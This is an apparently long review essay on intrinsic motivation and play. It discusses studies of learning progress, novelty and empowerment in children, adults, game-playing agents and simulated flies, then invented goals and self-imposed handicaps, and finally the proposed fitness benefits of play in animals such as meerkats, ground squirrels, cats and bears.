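Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, compared three measures in children around their fourth birthday. Each child played hide-and-seek on a touchscreen with three characters, who hid behind a long hedge. The child tapped where a character might be, earning nothing for a correct guess. The character then popped up, and the child could play with it again or switch to another.

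Each character had favourite hiding places, but one hid erratically around its usual spot, another moved to a new spot more often, and the third was in between in both respects. The researchers measured prediction error as the distance between the child's tap and the character, and learning progress as the fall in that distance from one turn to the next. They treated a character as more novel the less often the child had chosen it. They recruited 102 children and analysed data from 87, excluding the others mainly because they had not played enough with every character.

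When children switched, they tended to pick characters that were newer to them and characters for which the model predicted more learning progress. Expected prediction error had no detectable effect. These results agree with the same group's earlier findings in adults. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues reported that adults stayed longer where they were learning more, and that expected progress and novelty both influenced where they went next.

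The evidence that children followed learning progress is weaker than the evidence that they followed novelty. The odds of choosing a character rose by a factor of 1.42 for each unit of expected progress, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.02 to 1.99, barely excluding 1, which would mean no effect. Some children improved at the game, but the group showed no significant improvement, so for many of them "learning progress" may have been mostly luck from one guess to the next.

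Children who improved were more likely to stay with a character when their progress was high. Poli and colleagues write in their results section that children who did not improve also stayed when progress was high, but write in their discussion that these children left. The sign of the estimate agrees with the discussion. These children also tended to stay with familiar characters, perhaps because familiar things felt more under their control.

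The predictions also depend on how learning progress is defined. Suppose a child's guesses have been about 1 centimetre off, and then the character moves to a new corner and the next guess is 6 centimetres off. Learning progress, the earlier error minus the new one, is 1 − 6 = −5, so the formula predicts that the child will lose interest just when there is something new to learn. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024), a commentary on a review by Poli and colleagues, proposes ignoring the minus sign. The child's progress would then be 5, and the formula would predict that the child stays interested. This reward could still describe how children behave, even though it can trap an agent at the noisy screen.

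### Which elements lead to more elements?

Empowerment is hard to study in tasks where people's choices don't change the options they have later. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) therefore used Little Alchemy 2, an online game in which players start with earth, fire, water and air and combine elements in pairs to make new ones, such as lava from fire and earth. There are 720 elements to find, and players receive no reward for finding them. The data came from 29,493 players and about 4.7 million attempted combinations.

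Brändle and colleagues defined empowerment more loosely than engineers do. An element's empowerment was the number of new elements it could lead to when combined with others. "Human", made from clay and life, leads to 83, while "alien", made from space and life, leads only to a UFO. The rival measure, uncertainty, favoured elements that a player had seldom used:

uncertainty = √(log(total attempts) / (uses of the element + 1))

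After 100 attempts, an unused element scores about 2.1 (using natural logarithms), and one used nine times scores about 0.7. A player who followed only this measure would be equally interested in the elements "alien" and "human" if neither had been used.

Players were more likely to use a new element immediately if it had high empowerment, while simulated random players were not. They were also more likely to keep playing after creating empowering elements. Once empowerment was taken into account, however, they were less likely to continue after a success, and they tended to stop soon after finding an element that could not be used to make anything else. Brändle and colleagues suggest that players liked to end on a success.

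A mixture of empowerment and uncertainty described the players best. Players don't know the game's true list of combinations, so the empowerment model used neural networks trained on part of the list and the meanings of the words to approximate a player's guess that humans are more useful than aliens. In a version of the game without recognisable meanings, the effect of empowerment disappeared.

Little Alchemy 2 is closer to play than the monster task, because people came to it by choice and could leave at any time. But the players may not have found empowerment rewarding in itself. A reinforcement learner that received a reward of 1 for every new element and nothing for empowerment would still come to value "human" highly, because "human" predicts many later discoveries. On this account, discovery is the primary reward and "human" is a secondary one, like the kitchen door that predicts fish.

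The version without meanings cannot be used to decide between these accounts, because players who had no idea which elements would be useful could not have pursued either empowerment or future discoveries.

### Comparing people with game-playing agents

Another approach is to test whether the agents that behave most like people also score highly on a given measure. Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, did this with 26 pairs of agent and game. The games were three Atari games and a wood-chopping task in Minecraft. The agents included some that sought points, some that sought unpredictability, one that acted at random and one that did nothing.

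To make the calculations manageable, they shrank each picture to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness. They measured an agent's similarity to people as the number of different pictures both had seen, divided by the number either had seen. If people saw pictures A, B, C and D, and the agent saw C, D, E, F, G and H, they shared two out of eight, a similarity of 0.25. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with this similarity and with the game's own reward, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

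| Measure | Similarity to people | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input entropy (how varied and evenly spread the pictures were) | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Game reward | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Entropy and information gain thus correlated more strongly with similarity to people than the game's reward did, while empowerment correlated about as strongly as the reward. Entropy and information gain also correlated at 0.95 with each other, so this comparison gives little evidence about which of them resembles what people seek.

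These correlations are weaker evidence about human motives than they look. An agent that sees more pictures has more chances to see one that a person saw, so some correlation between variety and similarity is expected whatever people's motives are. The agent that did nothing came last on every measure in every game, which also raises the correlations. The overlap with people was small, at most about 3.5 per cent in Breakout and far less in Minecraft. Matusch and colleagues also note that they did not know what instructions the human players received.

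Du and colleagues later found a different ranking when they studied adults, children and agents in Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-style game (*What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?*, 2023). Entropy and empowerment were consistently associated with greater progress in people's exploration, but information gain was not.

### Twenty simulated flies

*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, October 2026) made the broadest comparison with an animal. It trained simulated fruit flies with 20 different intrinsic rewards and compared them with recordings from nine real flies. The recordings, which Brezovec and colleagues had published in 2023, showed each fly's brain activity as it walked on a floating ball in the dark. In one region, activity 15 to 8 seconds before a turn gave some indication of its direction.

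The 20 rewards belonged to three families. Seven were curiosity rewards, based on measures such as prediction error, learning progress or disagreement between models. Three were entropy rewards, which are higher when an agent's experiences are more varied. The other ten were competency rewards, made up of four versions of empowerment and six methods for learning distinguishable skills.

Each simulated fly had a realistic body with eyes, a sense of smell and jointed legs. Every tenth of a second, it chose one of seven movements: walk forward, turn left or right, turn hard left or right, stop or groom. The fly trained for 50 million choices in arenas with obstacles and odours. The researchers then stopped the training and put the fly on a virtual ball, without sight or smell, for nine half-hour sessions.

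For each agent, they tried to predict its own turns from its internal activity 15 to 8 seconds earlier, and then from its movement during the same period. They did the same for the real flies and compared the accuracies. They did not use the agents to predict what the real flies would do. Accuracy here is the average of the success rates for left and right turns, so always guessing "right" scores 50 per cent. The table gives some of the results.

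| Fly or reward | Left turns | Right turns | Accuracy from internal activity | Accuracy from movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 1,362 | 2,424 | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| DIAYN (distinguishable skills) | 894 | 785 | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Never Give Up (novelty) | 76 | 121 | 65.4% | 66.3% |
| γ-progress (learning progress) | 10,320 | 295 | 60.3% | 72.4% |
| MAX (disagreement) | 4 | 18,486 | 50.0% | 92.2% |
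| APT (entropy) | 252 | 534 | 51.6% | 53.4% |
| Untrained DIAYN agent | 195 | 189 | 53.9% | 52.3% |

Nine of the 20 agents never turned or turned in only one direction, so they had no accuracy to compare. DIAYN ("Diversity is All You Need") did best. It is a form of skill discovery, which rewards an agent for making its random label recognisable, in this case from what the agent senses. One label might come to mean "circle left" and another "mostly go straight".

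DIAYN's accuracies were higher than the flies', but the ratio between the accuracies was about 1.10 for both. Its sessions also differed from one another about as much as the real flies did. For example, one fly made 140 left turns and 2 right turns, while another made 27 left and 543 right. The other agents' sessions were usually much more alike. Combinations of DIAYN's internal signals also tracked turning and forward speed in a pattern similar to the one in the flies' brains.

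Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly may keep to one way of exploring while the population as a whole covers more ground. However, the test favoured DIAYN for a reason that has little to do with what rewards a fly. DIAYN kept one label for each half-hour session, so a session labelled "circle left" would produce mostly left turns. An observer who could read the label from the agent's internal activity would predict its turns well, even if the agent planned nothing in advance.

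The same problem could affect the real flies, because the researchers pooled turns from all nine. Based on the published turn counts, someone who knew only which fly was walking and always guessed its more common direction would score 61 per cent, not far below the 66.5 per cent from brain activity. Brezovec and colleagues also thought that some of the flies' bias came from small asymmetries in how each fly was fixed above the ball, so DIAYN may partly be matching how straight the flies were mounted.

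Kutscher and colleagues used an untrained DIAYN agent and another skill-learning agent, CSF, as controls. Both also kept one label per session, but their sessions differed much less than the trained DIAYN agent's, so the labels alone do not explain DIAYN's variety. However, they did only one training run per reward, and a second run might have ranked the rewards differently. The real flies also turned more than twice as often as the DIAYN agent. A fairer test would predict each fly's turns separately and give agents with other rewards some lasting individual differences too.

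### From choices back to rewards

Learning progress predicted exploration well in the monster task, novelty in a search task with a random region, empowerment in a game about combining things, and distinguishable skills in flies on a floating ball. People and flies may seek different things in different situations. But the studies also tested different sets of rewards, and each task made some rewards' effects easier to detect than others. For example, the monster task could not have shown an effect of empowerment, because every choice led back to the same four families.

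Several rewards can also predict the same choices. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) proposes that agents choose goals for their expected prediction error, meaning how much better a goal should turn out than the agent currently estimates. If a learnable game is really worth 0.8 to a player who thinks it is worth 0.3, its expected prediction error is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The error falls to 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 once the player has mastered the game and knows its value, and it is also 0 for an impossible game that the player knows is worthless. The player would therefore choose the learnable game and leave after mastering it, as learning progress also predicts. Gershman did not fit this theory to people's exploration, but data that favour learning progress over success rate cannot rule it out.

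Besides reward, a choice depends on what the player expects from each option, what it remembers, and how it turns preferences into actions. If a model gets any of these wrong, the fitting procedure may compensate by changing the reward. For example, a forgetful player might return to an old toy because it seems new again. If the model gives the player perfect memory, the fitted reward would show a preference for familiar things.

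Group averages can also hide individual preferences. If half the players in a group prefer hard tasks and half prefer easy ones, a model fitted to the whole group may show no preference. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* makes this point about group results in general. This is a good reason to fit a model to each person separately, as Ten and colleagues did.

Even a formula that predicted every choice might not be what the brain computes. A player might stay with a game while improving because improvement is a reward signal, because it suggests that the game will soon be fun, or because the player has decided to get good at games. Predicting the player's choices is not enough to tell which explanation is true.

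### An experiment to tell them apart

The most useful experiments would test cases where the rewards predict different choices. To separate learning progress from success rate, researchers could secretly adjust the difficulty of three games so that players averaged 60 per cent success on each. Success would rise from 40 to 80 per cent in one game, fall from 80 to 40 in another, and stay level in the third. Someone who cares only about success rate would have no preference. Someone who seeks improvement should choose the rising game, and someone who follows Chartouny and colleagues' formula should like the rising and falling games equally. If everyone had the same number of turns on each game before choosing freely, the games would be equally familiar, and the experiment would avoid the circularity that Ten and colleagues pointed out.

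Testing empowerment requires a different comparison, which could involve two people who see the same lamps light up in the same order. One person's buttons would light the lamps, and the other's would do nothing. A signal before each lamp lit up would let the other person predict it as well as the person in control. The lights would then be equally novel and predictable to both, so if the person in control played longer, novelty and prediction error would not explain the difference.

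To test whether the favoured measure is a reward, researchers could pair each game with a colour and later have players choose between the colours for an unrelated purpose, such as the background of a different game. If improvement is a primary reward, the colour paired with it should become a secondary reward, and players should prefer it even where it doesn't predict further improvement. In a similar test, the bumblebees preferred the colour of the chamber that had held balls.

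Dopamine recordings could help test whether animals are rewarded by success or by learning progress. Suppose a rat learning to knock a ball through a hoop improves by the same amount every day. If success is the reward and the rat expects its recent average, it does better than expected each day, and dopamine should keep rising above its usual level at successful shots. If learning progress is the reward, the rat should come to expect steady improvement, so the dopamine response should fade while the rat is still improving and return only when it starts to improve faster than before.

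## Why do players invent goals and accept needless costs?

In most studies of how people explore, the experimenters decide what there is to choose from, such as four families of monsters. Children at play often make up the task themselves, such as going down a slide backwards or crossing the dining room without touching the floor. A theory of curiosity can predict which of several activities a child will prefer, but it does not explain where the rule about the floor came from or why the child obeys it. The rule also makes the trip harder, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner rewarded for reaching the far side of the room would just walk across.

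### The long way to the stickers

Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, tested whether children go to needless effort when they play. Each of 38 children aged four and five ran an errand in one room and played in another. One room had a box of stickers at the centre of a spiral of coloured dots and tape on the carpet. The other had a cup of pencils on a low desk and more pencils on the wall, some so high that a child had to stretch or jump to reach them. For the errand, the experimenter said she needed the stickers or a pencil and asked the child to help. For play, she suggested a game of trying to get them.

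In a second pair of experiments, children searched for a ball in one drawer or twelve, or for a musical button on a toy with two buttons or eight. They first needed the ball so they could roll it down a ramp, or the music to make a puppet dance, and the target might be in either set. Then the experimenter proposed hide-and-seek and asked which set they wanted to play with. The table shows how many children chose the option that took more effort: a pencil from the wall, a roundabout or awkward way to the stickers, or the larger set.

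| Task | Needed the object | Playing |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 0 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Pencils | 7 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Search, ages 4–5 | 9 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Search repeated, ages 4–5 | 10 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Search, age 3 | 17 of 29 | 22 of 29 |

The difference for pencils alone could be due to chance, but the two fetching tasks together showed a clear difference. It also held when Chu and Schulz looked only at each child's first task, so the children were not just reacting to a change of instructions. The three-year-olds' results are harder to interpret. They tended to choose the larger set either way, and only 12 of the 29 could say which set would be easier to search, compared with about three-quarters of the older children.

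The children who chose the option that took more effort still carried it out with care. All 13 who took a pencil from the wall while playing reached straight up for it. Of the 12 who did not go straight to the stickers, 11 kept to the spiral. One child went round five times, at one point putting the stickers back so that she could do another lap. Chu and Schulz call such behaviour "conditionally rational", meaning that it is efficient given the child's own rule.

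Children also seem to recognise play in others by its inefficiency. In another experiment, 24 children aged three to six saw pairs of characters do the same job, one efficiently and the other inefficiently. For instance, one ran straight to a key to fetch it, while the other hopped round in a circle. When asked who was playing, 14 children chose the inefficient character in all three stories and nine did so in two. However, the children had to choose one of the characters, and the inefficient ones were more eye-catching.

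### Would curiosity produce the same behaviour?

The search experiments are weaker evidence against curiosity than they seem, because changing the instructions also changed which choice was most informative. When the children needed the ball, it was equally likely to be in the single drawer or among the twelve. Opening the single drawer would show which, a gain of 1 bit, while opening one of the twelve would give about 0.25 bits on average. In hide-and-seek, a child who expected the ball to be in whichever set she chose would learn nothing from opening the single drawer, but finding the ball among the twelve would give her log₂12, or about 3.6 bits. An agent rewarded for information gain would therefore also have switched to the larger set.

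The spiral is harder to explain. The children could see the whole path, so walking it revealed almost nothing about the room. A reward for novelty might still have drawn them onto it, and might have been outweighed during the errand because an adult was waiting. But novelty gives no reason to stay on the line, since wandering off would bring more variety, and it fades with each lap, yet six children went round twice. The simplest explanation is that following the line was part of what they were trying to do.

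The instructions may have influenced the result. The experimenter spoke of playing a game, and the children may have been acting on their idea of what a game is. The spiral also suggested a rule, so most of the children adopted a goal more than they invented one. A few added something of their own. One walked the spiral backwards, and another used her first pencil to swat at a second.

Chu and Schulz suggest that play may reward thinking more than learning. New information is often scarce, but a child in a familiar room can always make up a problem. If she decides to reach the sofa without touching the floor, she might think of using cushions as stepping stones, a plan she would have no reason to consider if she could simply walk there.

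Chu and Schulz argue that a player who explored whatever she expected to be most informative would be relying on her existing beliefs about how to learn, which may be incomplete. An arbitrary handicap forces her to try methods she would normally reject. Oudeyer objected to exact calculations of information gain for a similar reason.

Chu and Schulz acknowledge that this is speculative. They did not test whether children who took the long way round later had better ideas. Even if they did, a later benefit does not explain why the detour is rewarding at the time. Chu and Schulz propose that people find it intrinsically rewarding to change their own costs and rewards, but the children might just have enjoyed deciding for themselves. The argument also applies less to kittens than to children. Other animals do handicap themselves, as when crows and monkeys balance on unstable branches, but these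 handicaps stay close to their species' ordinary movements.

### Turning a game into a score

A reinforcement learner can pursue an invented goal only if something converts the goal into reward signals. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) represented goals as short programs that score a record of what a player does. They asked people online to explore a simulation of a child's bedroom and invent a single-player game with a scoring system, then translated 98 of these games into programs by hand.

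One recurring element was throwing a ball into a bin. With a value of one point chosen here for illustration, the scoring rule is:

score = number of times that, in this order,

1. the player stands on the rug holding a ball,
2. the player lets go and the ball moves,
3. the ball comes to rest in the bin.

Suppose a player throws five balls from the rug and three land in the bin. She then carries the other two over and drops them in. Her score is still 3. A reward that counted balls in the bin would give her 5, and she could earn that most easily by carrying all five. The scoring rule makes throwing from a distance part of the goal, just as the spiral made the long way round part of getting the stickers.

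People built their games largely from familiar parts. They threw balls and stacked blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls. The five most common structures accounted for almost half of all occurrences in the programs, although half of the 126 different structures appeared only once.

Davidson and colleagues then built a system to generate new games. It gave each program a human-likeness score, a weighted sum of features such as whether the program used everything it defined and whether people had ever done what it required. They set the weights by comparing the real games with about 100,000 versions in which they had randomly replaced part of the program. The system sorted its own games into 2,000 slots according to their ingredients, such as throwing or building. It repeatedly altered a game or swapped parts between two, and kept the result if its slot was empty or held a lower-scoring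 game. A high-scoring throwing game therefore could not replace a lower-scoring building game.

A hundred other people rated a selection of games from 1 to 5. For fun, human games averaged 2.5, generated games from the same slots 2.4, and generated games from slots without a human game 2.1. For human-likeness, the averages were 2.8, 2.7 and 2.1, in the same order. Ratings did not differ reliably between human games and generated games from the same slots. But the raters agreed poorly with one another, and a language model had rewritten all the game descriptions, which may have hidden some differences. One generated game rewarded throwing balls but took points away when they landed in the bin.

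The generator is a fairly simple process, yet it can produce new reward functions that people find about as appealing as the ones people create. It does not explain why anyone would want to play, because it scores games by their resemblance to human ones. Davidson and colleagues suggest that later versions could also consider novelty, empowerment or learning progress.

### Choosing a goal

Gershman instead starts from the motive, with a theory of subjective functions that has two levels. The lower level is an ordinary reinforcement learner that gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. The upper level chooses the goal, using a measure that depends on the agent's own state. If the upper level always chose the goal with the highest value, it would keep picking the nearest easy one. If it could make every outcome rewarding, even being eaten, the agent would be content with anything.

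His measure, expected prediction error, is meant to avoid both problems, because it falls to zero once an agent has mastered a goal or expects reward everywhere. The measure also explains why an agent would pursue its chosen goal efficiently. Suppose an attempt takes two steps, from s₀ through s₁ to the end. If the value estimates stay fixed during the attempt, the discounted prediction errors add up to

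[r₁ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀)] + γ[r₂ − V(s₁)] = r₁ + γr₂ − V(s₀)

The two terms containing V(s₁) cancel, leaving the return minus the agent's first estimate of it. Since that estimate is fixed, the agent can increase its total surprise only by increasing its return, which means reaching the goal sooner or more reliably. Gershman links this to the children's behaviour. He thinks they chose jumping and spiral-walking because the outcomes were less predictable and let them learn something about their own abilities, and then carried out the plan efficiently.

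The theory does not fully explain how an agent chooses a goal. To expect a pleasant surprise, the agent must suspect that its own estimate is too low, but then it could just raise the estimate. It might learn from experience that certain kinds of goal tend to turn out better than expected, but Gershman has not yet developed the theory into a practical algorithm.

In Gershman's framework, goals are also states to reach, and the straight path and the spiral end at the same box of stickers. If the agent is rewarded only for reaching the box, the spiral wastes time. To prefer the spiral, the agent would need a reward that depends on the route, such as one of Davidson and colleagues' programs. Gershman says his framework extends easily to other adjustable reward functions, but a designer would still have to specify what the agent can adjust.

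### Agents that choose goals, and a robot that likes order

Artificial agents have chosen among goals or skills since at least 2007. Gershman describes a design from that year by Schembri and colleagues in which a "selector" handed control to one of several "experts", each learning its own way of acting. During a "childhood" phase, the selector's reward was the chosen expert's reward prediction error, so it learned to choose experts that were doing better than expected. In other designs, the agent chooses goals by how fast it is improving at them. In 2025, Parker and Sheppard applied a preference for positive prediction errors to individual actions. Davidson and colleagues point out that artificial agents' self-chosen goals usually concern the positions of objects or come from short verbal descriptions, and are much less varied than the games people invent.

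Sancaktar, Piater and Martius (2023), in *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play*, rewarded a simulated robot arm for orderly arrangements of blocks. Agents that seek uncertainty tend to throw and flip things, because tiny differences in a throw lead to very different results, so they get little practice at building. The new reward was higher when the same spatial relation occurred again and again:

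reward = sum over all relations x of p(x) × log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of block pairs with relation x, in this case the horizontal offset between them. Three scattered blocks have three different offsets, and the reward is −1.58. In an evenly spaced line, both pairs of neighbours have the same offset, so the reward rises to −0.92. In a tower, all the offsets are zero and the reward is 0, the maximum.

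With this reward alone, the robot could line up blocks and then leave them untouched for the rest of the session because it found no plan to improve the pattern. Sancaktar and colleagues therefore added a reward for disagreement between models. After free play, they gave the robot new tasks and let it plan with what it had learned, without further practice. The table gives its success rates.

| Reward during free play | Tower of 3 | Pyramid of 5 | Moving blocks | Throwing |
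|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularity and disagreement | 75% | 49% | 90% | 32% |
| Regularity only | 64% | 25% | 74% | 21% |
| Disagreement only | 40% | 14% | 90% | 49% |

Adding a reward for regularity made the robot better at building and worse at throwing, so it shifted practice towards one kind of task rather than making play more useful in general. In a separate test, where the robot planned with a perfect simulator, it copied a pyramid standing out of its reach in 73 per cent of 15 attempts, although nobody had given it a pyramid as a goal. Its reward formula never changed, even though the robot looked as if it had set itself a task. The formula also gave it no reason to build the pyramid by a harder method than necessary.

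### Are invented goals chosen for learning progress?

Play could still be curiosity if children invent goals because they expect to get better at them. Four-year-olds do show some preference for activities in which they expect to improve. This could explain why a child tries to jump higher each time, but it explains less well why children walked the spiral. Nearly all who walked it kept to the line, so they had little room to improve at that, though they may have been getting faster or steadier. Chu and Schulz did not measure improvement from lap to lap.

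Some adult goals fit even less well. Davidson and colleagues mention Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. Gershman mentions Bruce Masters, who holds a record for visiting 46,495 pubs. Near the end, neither was probably still improving much at parking or visiting pubs. They were presumably learning something, such as what the next pub looked like, but if any new fact counts as progress, the reply fits every possible goal and so can't predict which ones people will choose.

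To test whether children choose goals for learning progress, researchers could have them practise one winding path until their speed and accuracy stopped improving, and another only until they began to improve. If they do, they should pick the second path when invited to play. Chu and Schulz suggest another test, which they have not run. They predict that children would rather tidy pencils into a box with no bottom than into an ordinary one. The missing bottom is a surprise only once, so if children kept choosing that box, learning progress would be a poor explanation.

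Even if learning progress did predict which goals children keep, it would not explain how children come up with those goals. A measure of progress can rank two goals, such as crossing the room without touching the floor and crossing it backwards, only after the child has thought of both.

### What a reward-based account must add

One possible addition is a reward for having a goal, whatever it is. The child would then be rewarded for trying to keep off the floor as well as for reaching the sofa. This would explain why arbitrary goals appeal to people, but her brain would still need a way to make new reward functions. It would have to assemble a rule such as "follow the line to the box" and produce a reward signal when she kept to it. Ordinary reinforcement learning could then teach her how to earn that reward. The longer route would no longer be needless effort, because the shorter one would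 not earn the reward under her temporary rule.

Researchers could test whether having a goal is rewarding in itself by letting one child invent a game and then teach it to another. If having a goal is enough, both children should play for about the same amount of time. If the pleasure comes from inventing the goal, the inventor should play longer, or the second child should start changing the rules.

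Zebra finches may offer a partial precedent for the temporary reward function, since a young male seems to judge his singing against a song he remembers, whereas a child at play would judge herself against a rule she had just made up. Researchers could test for temporary reward functions in rats by teaching them two games in the same arena, with a move that counts as success in only one of them. If the rules of the current game determine the reward signal, dopamine should rise when a rat unexpectedly completes that move, but only in the game where it counts. This result would show that a rat's brain can switch between reward functions, but not that a rat can invent one.

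## What benefits does play bring, and when?

Chu and Schulz left open whether the needless problems that children set themselves help them later. Research on animals has a similar gap. Sharpe (2005) noted in *Play and social relationships in the meerkat (Suricata suricatta)* that biologists had proposed more than 30 functions for play in over three decades and still did not know what it was for. Many people nevertheless assume that young animals play as practice for adult life.

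A benefit here means something that raises an animal's fitness, meaning its reproductive success. The proposed benefits come at different times, so researchers have to look for them in different ways.

| When | Proposed benefit | What researchers should find |
|---|---|---|
| Within minutes or hours | Less tension, more tolerance, knowledge of a partner's strength | Animals fight less just after playing |
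| Before adulthood | Better movement, social skill and judgement of danger | Young animals that play more improve faster |
| In adulthood | Better fighting, hunting, mating and survival | Adults that played more when young do better |

### What play costs

The main reason to expect play to bring benefits is that it uses time and energy and can expose animals to predators. *Sex-Specific Variation of Social Play in Wild Immature Tibetan Macaques, Macaca thibetana* reports that play takes up to 18 per cent of the day for infants and 10 per cent for juveniles in various social mammals. Meerkats spend only about 3 per cent of their day playing. In Natural History's *Meerkats At Play* (2007), Sharpe describes two pups that were playing at the foot of a dune, a long run from the burrow, when an eagle appeared. They escaped, and she thought the energy used in play was a bigger disadvantage than the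 danger. Pups that outgrow their siblings become better at finding food and are more likely to become dominant and breed, so a pup that uses energy to wrestle instead of grow may have fewer young.

Play can also spread disease. Pellis, Pellis and Himmler (2014), in *How Play Makes for a More Adaptable Brain*, mention wild chimpanzees in West Africa that pass on lethal infections while play fighting, which may kill many juveniles in some years.

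If play had these disadvantages and no benefits, natural selection should favour animals that played less. *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context*, a study of wild orangutans, therefore presents play as likely to have a value of its own. But this argument doesn't show what that value is, and it is weaker if the disadvantages are small. Sharpe found that meerkats adjust how much they play to how much energy they take in. An animal that plays mainly when it has energy to spare loses less by playing than one that plays regardless.

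### Calmer meals

For *Immediate and Delayed Benefits of Play Behaviour*, Palagi, Cordoni and Borgognini Tarli (2004) watched 19 chimpanzees in a French zoo for 344 hours, including 150 feeding sessions. They compared the 25 minutes before food arrived with the meal, the 25 minutes after it and a period in mid-morning. Adult females played with other chimpanzees' young most often just before meals, when competition was about to start, but did not play more with their own offspring then. Adults that played more with a youngster before meals also tended to sit in contact with its adult relatives while eating (correlation 0.52 across 34 pairs).

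This fits the idea that play reduces tension, but Palagi and colleagues acknowledge that something else could make the same animals friendly in both situations. The 34 pairs also came from only ten adults, so they are not independent. The study did not measure whether chimpanzees fought less or were less stressed after playing.

Palagi, Paoli and Borgognini Tarli (2006) found a similar link in bonobos, where adults that played together more also fed together more. But the pattern is not universal, as golden lion tamarins usually play after foraging.

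Sharpe tested more directly whether play makes meerkats more tolerant of each other around food. Pups compete fiercely to stand next to a generous adult, and she recorded what happened when one pup came within a metre of another. Pairs that had played in the previous ten minutes were just as likely to attack each other as pairs that had not. Pairs that generally preferred to play together also fought as often as other pairs. So play doesn't seem to make meerkats more tolerant around food, even though they depend on cooperation and would benefit from being more tolerant.

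Animals might also learn from play how strong they and their partners are. Palagi and colleagues suggest that this is especially useful just before food arrives. Young meerkats preferred partners of similar age, size and ability, as animals testing themselves might, but Sharpe found little evidence that self-assessment was the reason.

### Two weeks in a ground squirrel's life

Benefits of play that appear before adulthood are easier to study in Belding's ground squirrels, because they do most of their playing in their first two weeks above ground. *Play behavior and motor development in juvenile Belding's ground squirrels (Spermophilus beldingi)* (2004) reports that the young climbed larger boxes over this period, and cites this as support for the idea that they choose the hardest challenges. But growing squirrels might manage larger boxes without help from play.

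An experiment can separate the effects of practice from those of growth. Ryan, Kuan and Nunes (2024), in *Disruption of social play influences development of caution in juvenile ground squirrels*, randomly assigned 21 wild litters to three groups and analysed data from 115 young. In the first group, whenever squirrels started playing, a researcher walked towards them until they stopped. In the second, the researcher walked through the area every five minutes but waited for any play to finish first. The third group played undisturbed. The interruptions reduced play to 2.2 bouts an hour, compared with about 4 in the other groups, and the average bout lasted 10 seconds instead of 21.

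To measure caution, a person walked towards each squirrel at the beginning and end of the two weeks. By the end, squirrels in both control groups fled at 1.7 times their original distance, compared with 1.2 times for those whose play had been interrupted. That works out as an average increase from 6.2 to roughly 10.5 metres for the controls, and from 7.1 to roughly 8.5 metres for the others. There was a similar difference in how far away squirrels noticed the person, but it narrowly missed statistical significance.

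The experiment is better evidence than a correlation, since healthier litters could end up in the control groups only by chance. But the squirrels whose play was interrupted may just have got used to people. A person had repeatedly walked straight at them without harming them, and then did the same in the test. The second group was meant to control for disturbance, but Ryan and colleagues describe its disturbances as relatively infrequent and mild. A test with a model hawk or a recorded alarm call would avoid this problem. It would also help to know whether the warier squirrels lived longer, because fleeing more often leaves less time to feed.

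### Fighting and hunting

Meerkats should be good animals for testing whether play improves adult fighting, since serious fights decide who becomes dominant and breeds. Sharpe followed 45 pups from eight litters and found that play fighting did not improve their later fighting skill. Those who won dominance had played no more often, and no more successfully, than the littermates they defeated. Meerkats that played more did not help their group more or stay in it longer, and they did not leave it with their favourite playmates.

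Comparing littermates is a strength, because they share a mother and much of their early environment. The comparison could still miss a benefit if play made a pup more skilful but slowed its growth, since the two effects might cancel out in a fight. Sharpe concluded that play is unlikely to serve these purposes in any mammal, which is too broad a conclusion to draw from one species. Pellis and colleagues cite a study of wild marmots in which juvenile play was correlated with later dominance, but a strong young marmot might well win both in play and in later contests without learning anything from play.

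A kitten playing with a ball is the best-known example of play as practice. *Effects of the mother, object play, and adult experience on predation* (Caro, 1980) examined whether such play makes cats better hunters. In his doctoral thesis on the same subject, Caro reported that object play did not affect predatory behaviour, but experience with real prey did. Cats that had met a type of prey as kittens were better at catching it as adults, but this helped them little with other types. Kittens also became better hunters if their mother was there when they met prey.

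If learning about one kind of prey barely helps a cat with another, it makes sense that playing with a ball teaches it little about catching mice. Some kittens that hunted badly became competent adult hunters, and experience in adulthood also improved hunting. So even if playing with objects gave a kitten a head start, other kittens might catch up.

Studies of other species have found similar results. Knowable Magazine describes a 2020 study of captive small-clawed otters in which the keenest rock jugglers were no better than other otters at getting food out of puzzles. It also reports that a 2013 review of research on children's pretend play, by Angeline Lillard and colleagues, found no consistent advantage in creativity, intelligence, problem-solving or social skills. These results count against broad claims that playing more makes an animal or child more capable, but play might still improve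 some skill that the studies didn't test.

### Playful bears live longer, but why?

Brown bears provide some of the most direct evidence linking play to fitness. Fagen and Fagen (2009, *Play behaviour and multi-year juvenile survival in free-ranging brown bears, Ursus arctos*) studied cubs at Pack Creek in Alaska between 1985 and 1994 and found that those that played more were more likely to survive to independence.

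Healthy, well-fed animals tend to play more and are also more likely to survive, so a link between play and survival doesn't show that play helps. Suppose 50 well-fed cubs play a lot and 40 survive, while 50 hungry cubs play little and 20 survive. The playful cubs would survive twice as often even if play had no effect. *Evidence for litter differences in play behaviour in pre-weaned pigs* supports this concern, as litters that grew faster also played more. It lists deer, sheep, meerkats and primates as animals that play less when food is short, although in one experiment kittens played more after a drug interrupted their mother's milk.

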